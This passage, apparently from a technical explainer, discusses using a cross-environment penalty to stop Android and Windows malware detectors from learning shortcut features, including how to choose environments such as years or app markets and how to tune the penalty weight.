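Ordinary training selects the shortcut because its average loss is lower, but the penalty makes the behaviour rule the better choice. This method requires someone to choose environments in which the shortcut's strength differs, though they don't have to specify the shortcut itself. If the shortcut's loss were 0.05 in both environments, its penalty would be zero and training would still select it.

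The method also assumes that real signs of malice work equally well everywhere. If malware changed and the behaviour rule's losses became 0.10 and 0.30, its objective would rise to 0.30, and training would again favour the shortcut. This is a serious problem for Android malware, where drift also changes the useful features, so a strong penalty could remove much of what makes the detector useful.

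Each environment also needs examples of both classes. LAMDA has benign and malicious apps in every year it covers, so its years could serve as environments. Comparing years might expose a feature that reflects an app's age, but not one that reflects its market in the same way every year. Using markets as environments would address that second kind of feature directly, but nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps come from Google Play, so the other markets have almost none.

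If researchers can obtain both classes from every market, they may not need the penalty. Combining equal amounts of data from the earlier "split" and "reversed split" datasets would make the market uninformative, so relying on it would not reduce the ordinary training loss. The penalty is more useful when a correlation has the same direction everywhere but varies in strength, because pooling the data then leaves the shortcut in place.

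Researchers also have to choose β without looking at the final test data, so they need to set aside another environment for tuning. For Windows malware, Mohammed and Zhang leave training objectives that ignore artifacts to future work. Packed and unpacked files would be natural environments for testing such objectives, but their dataset has no unpacked malware.
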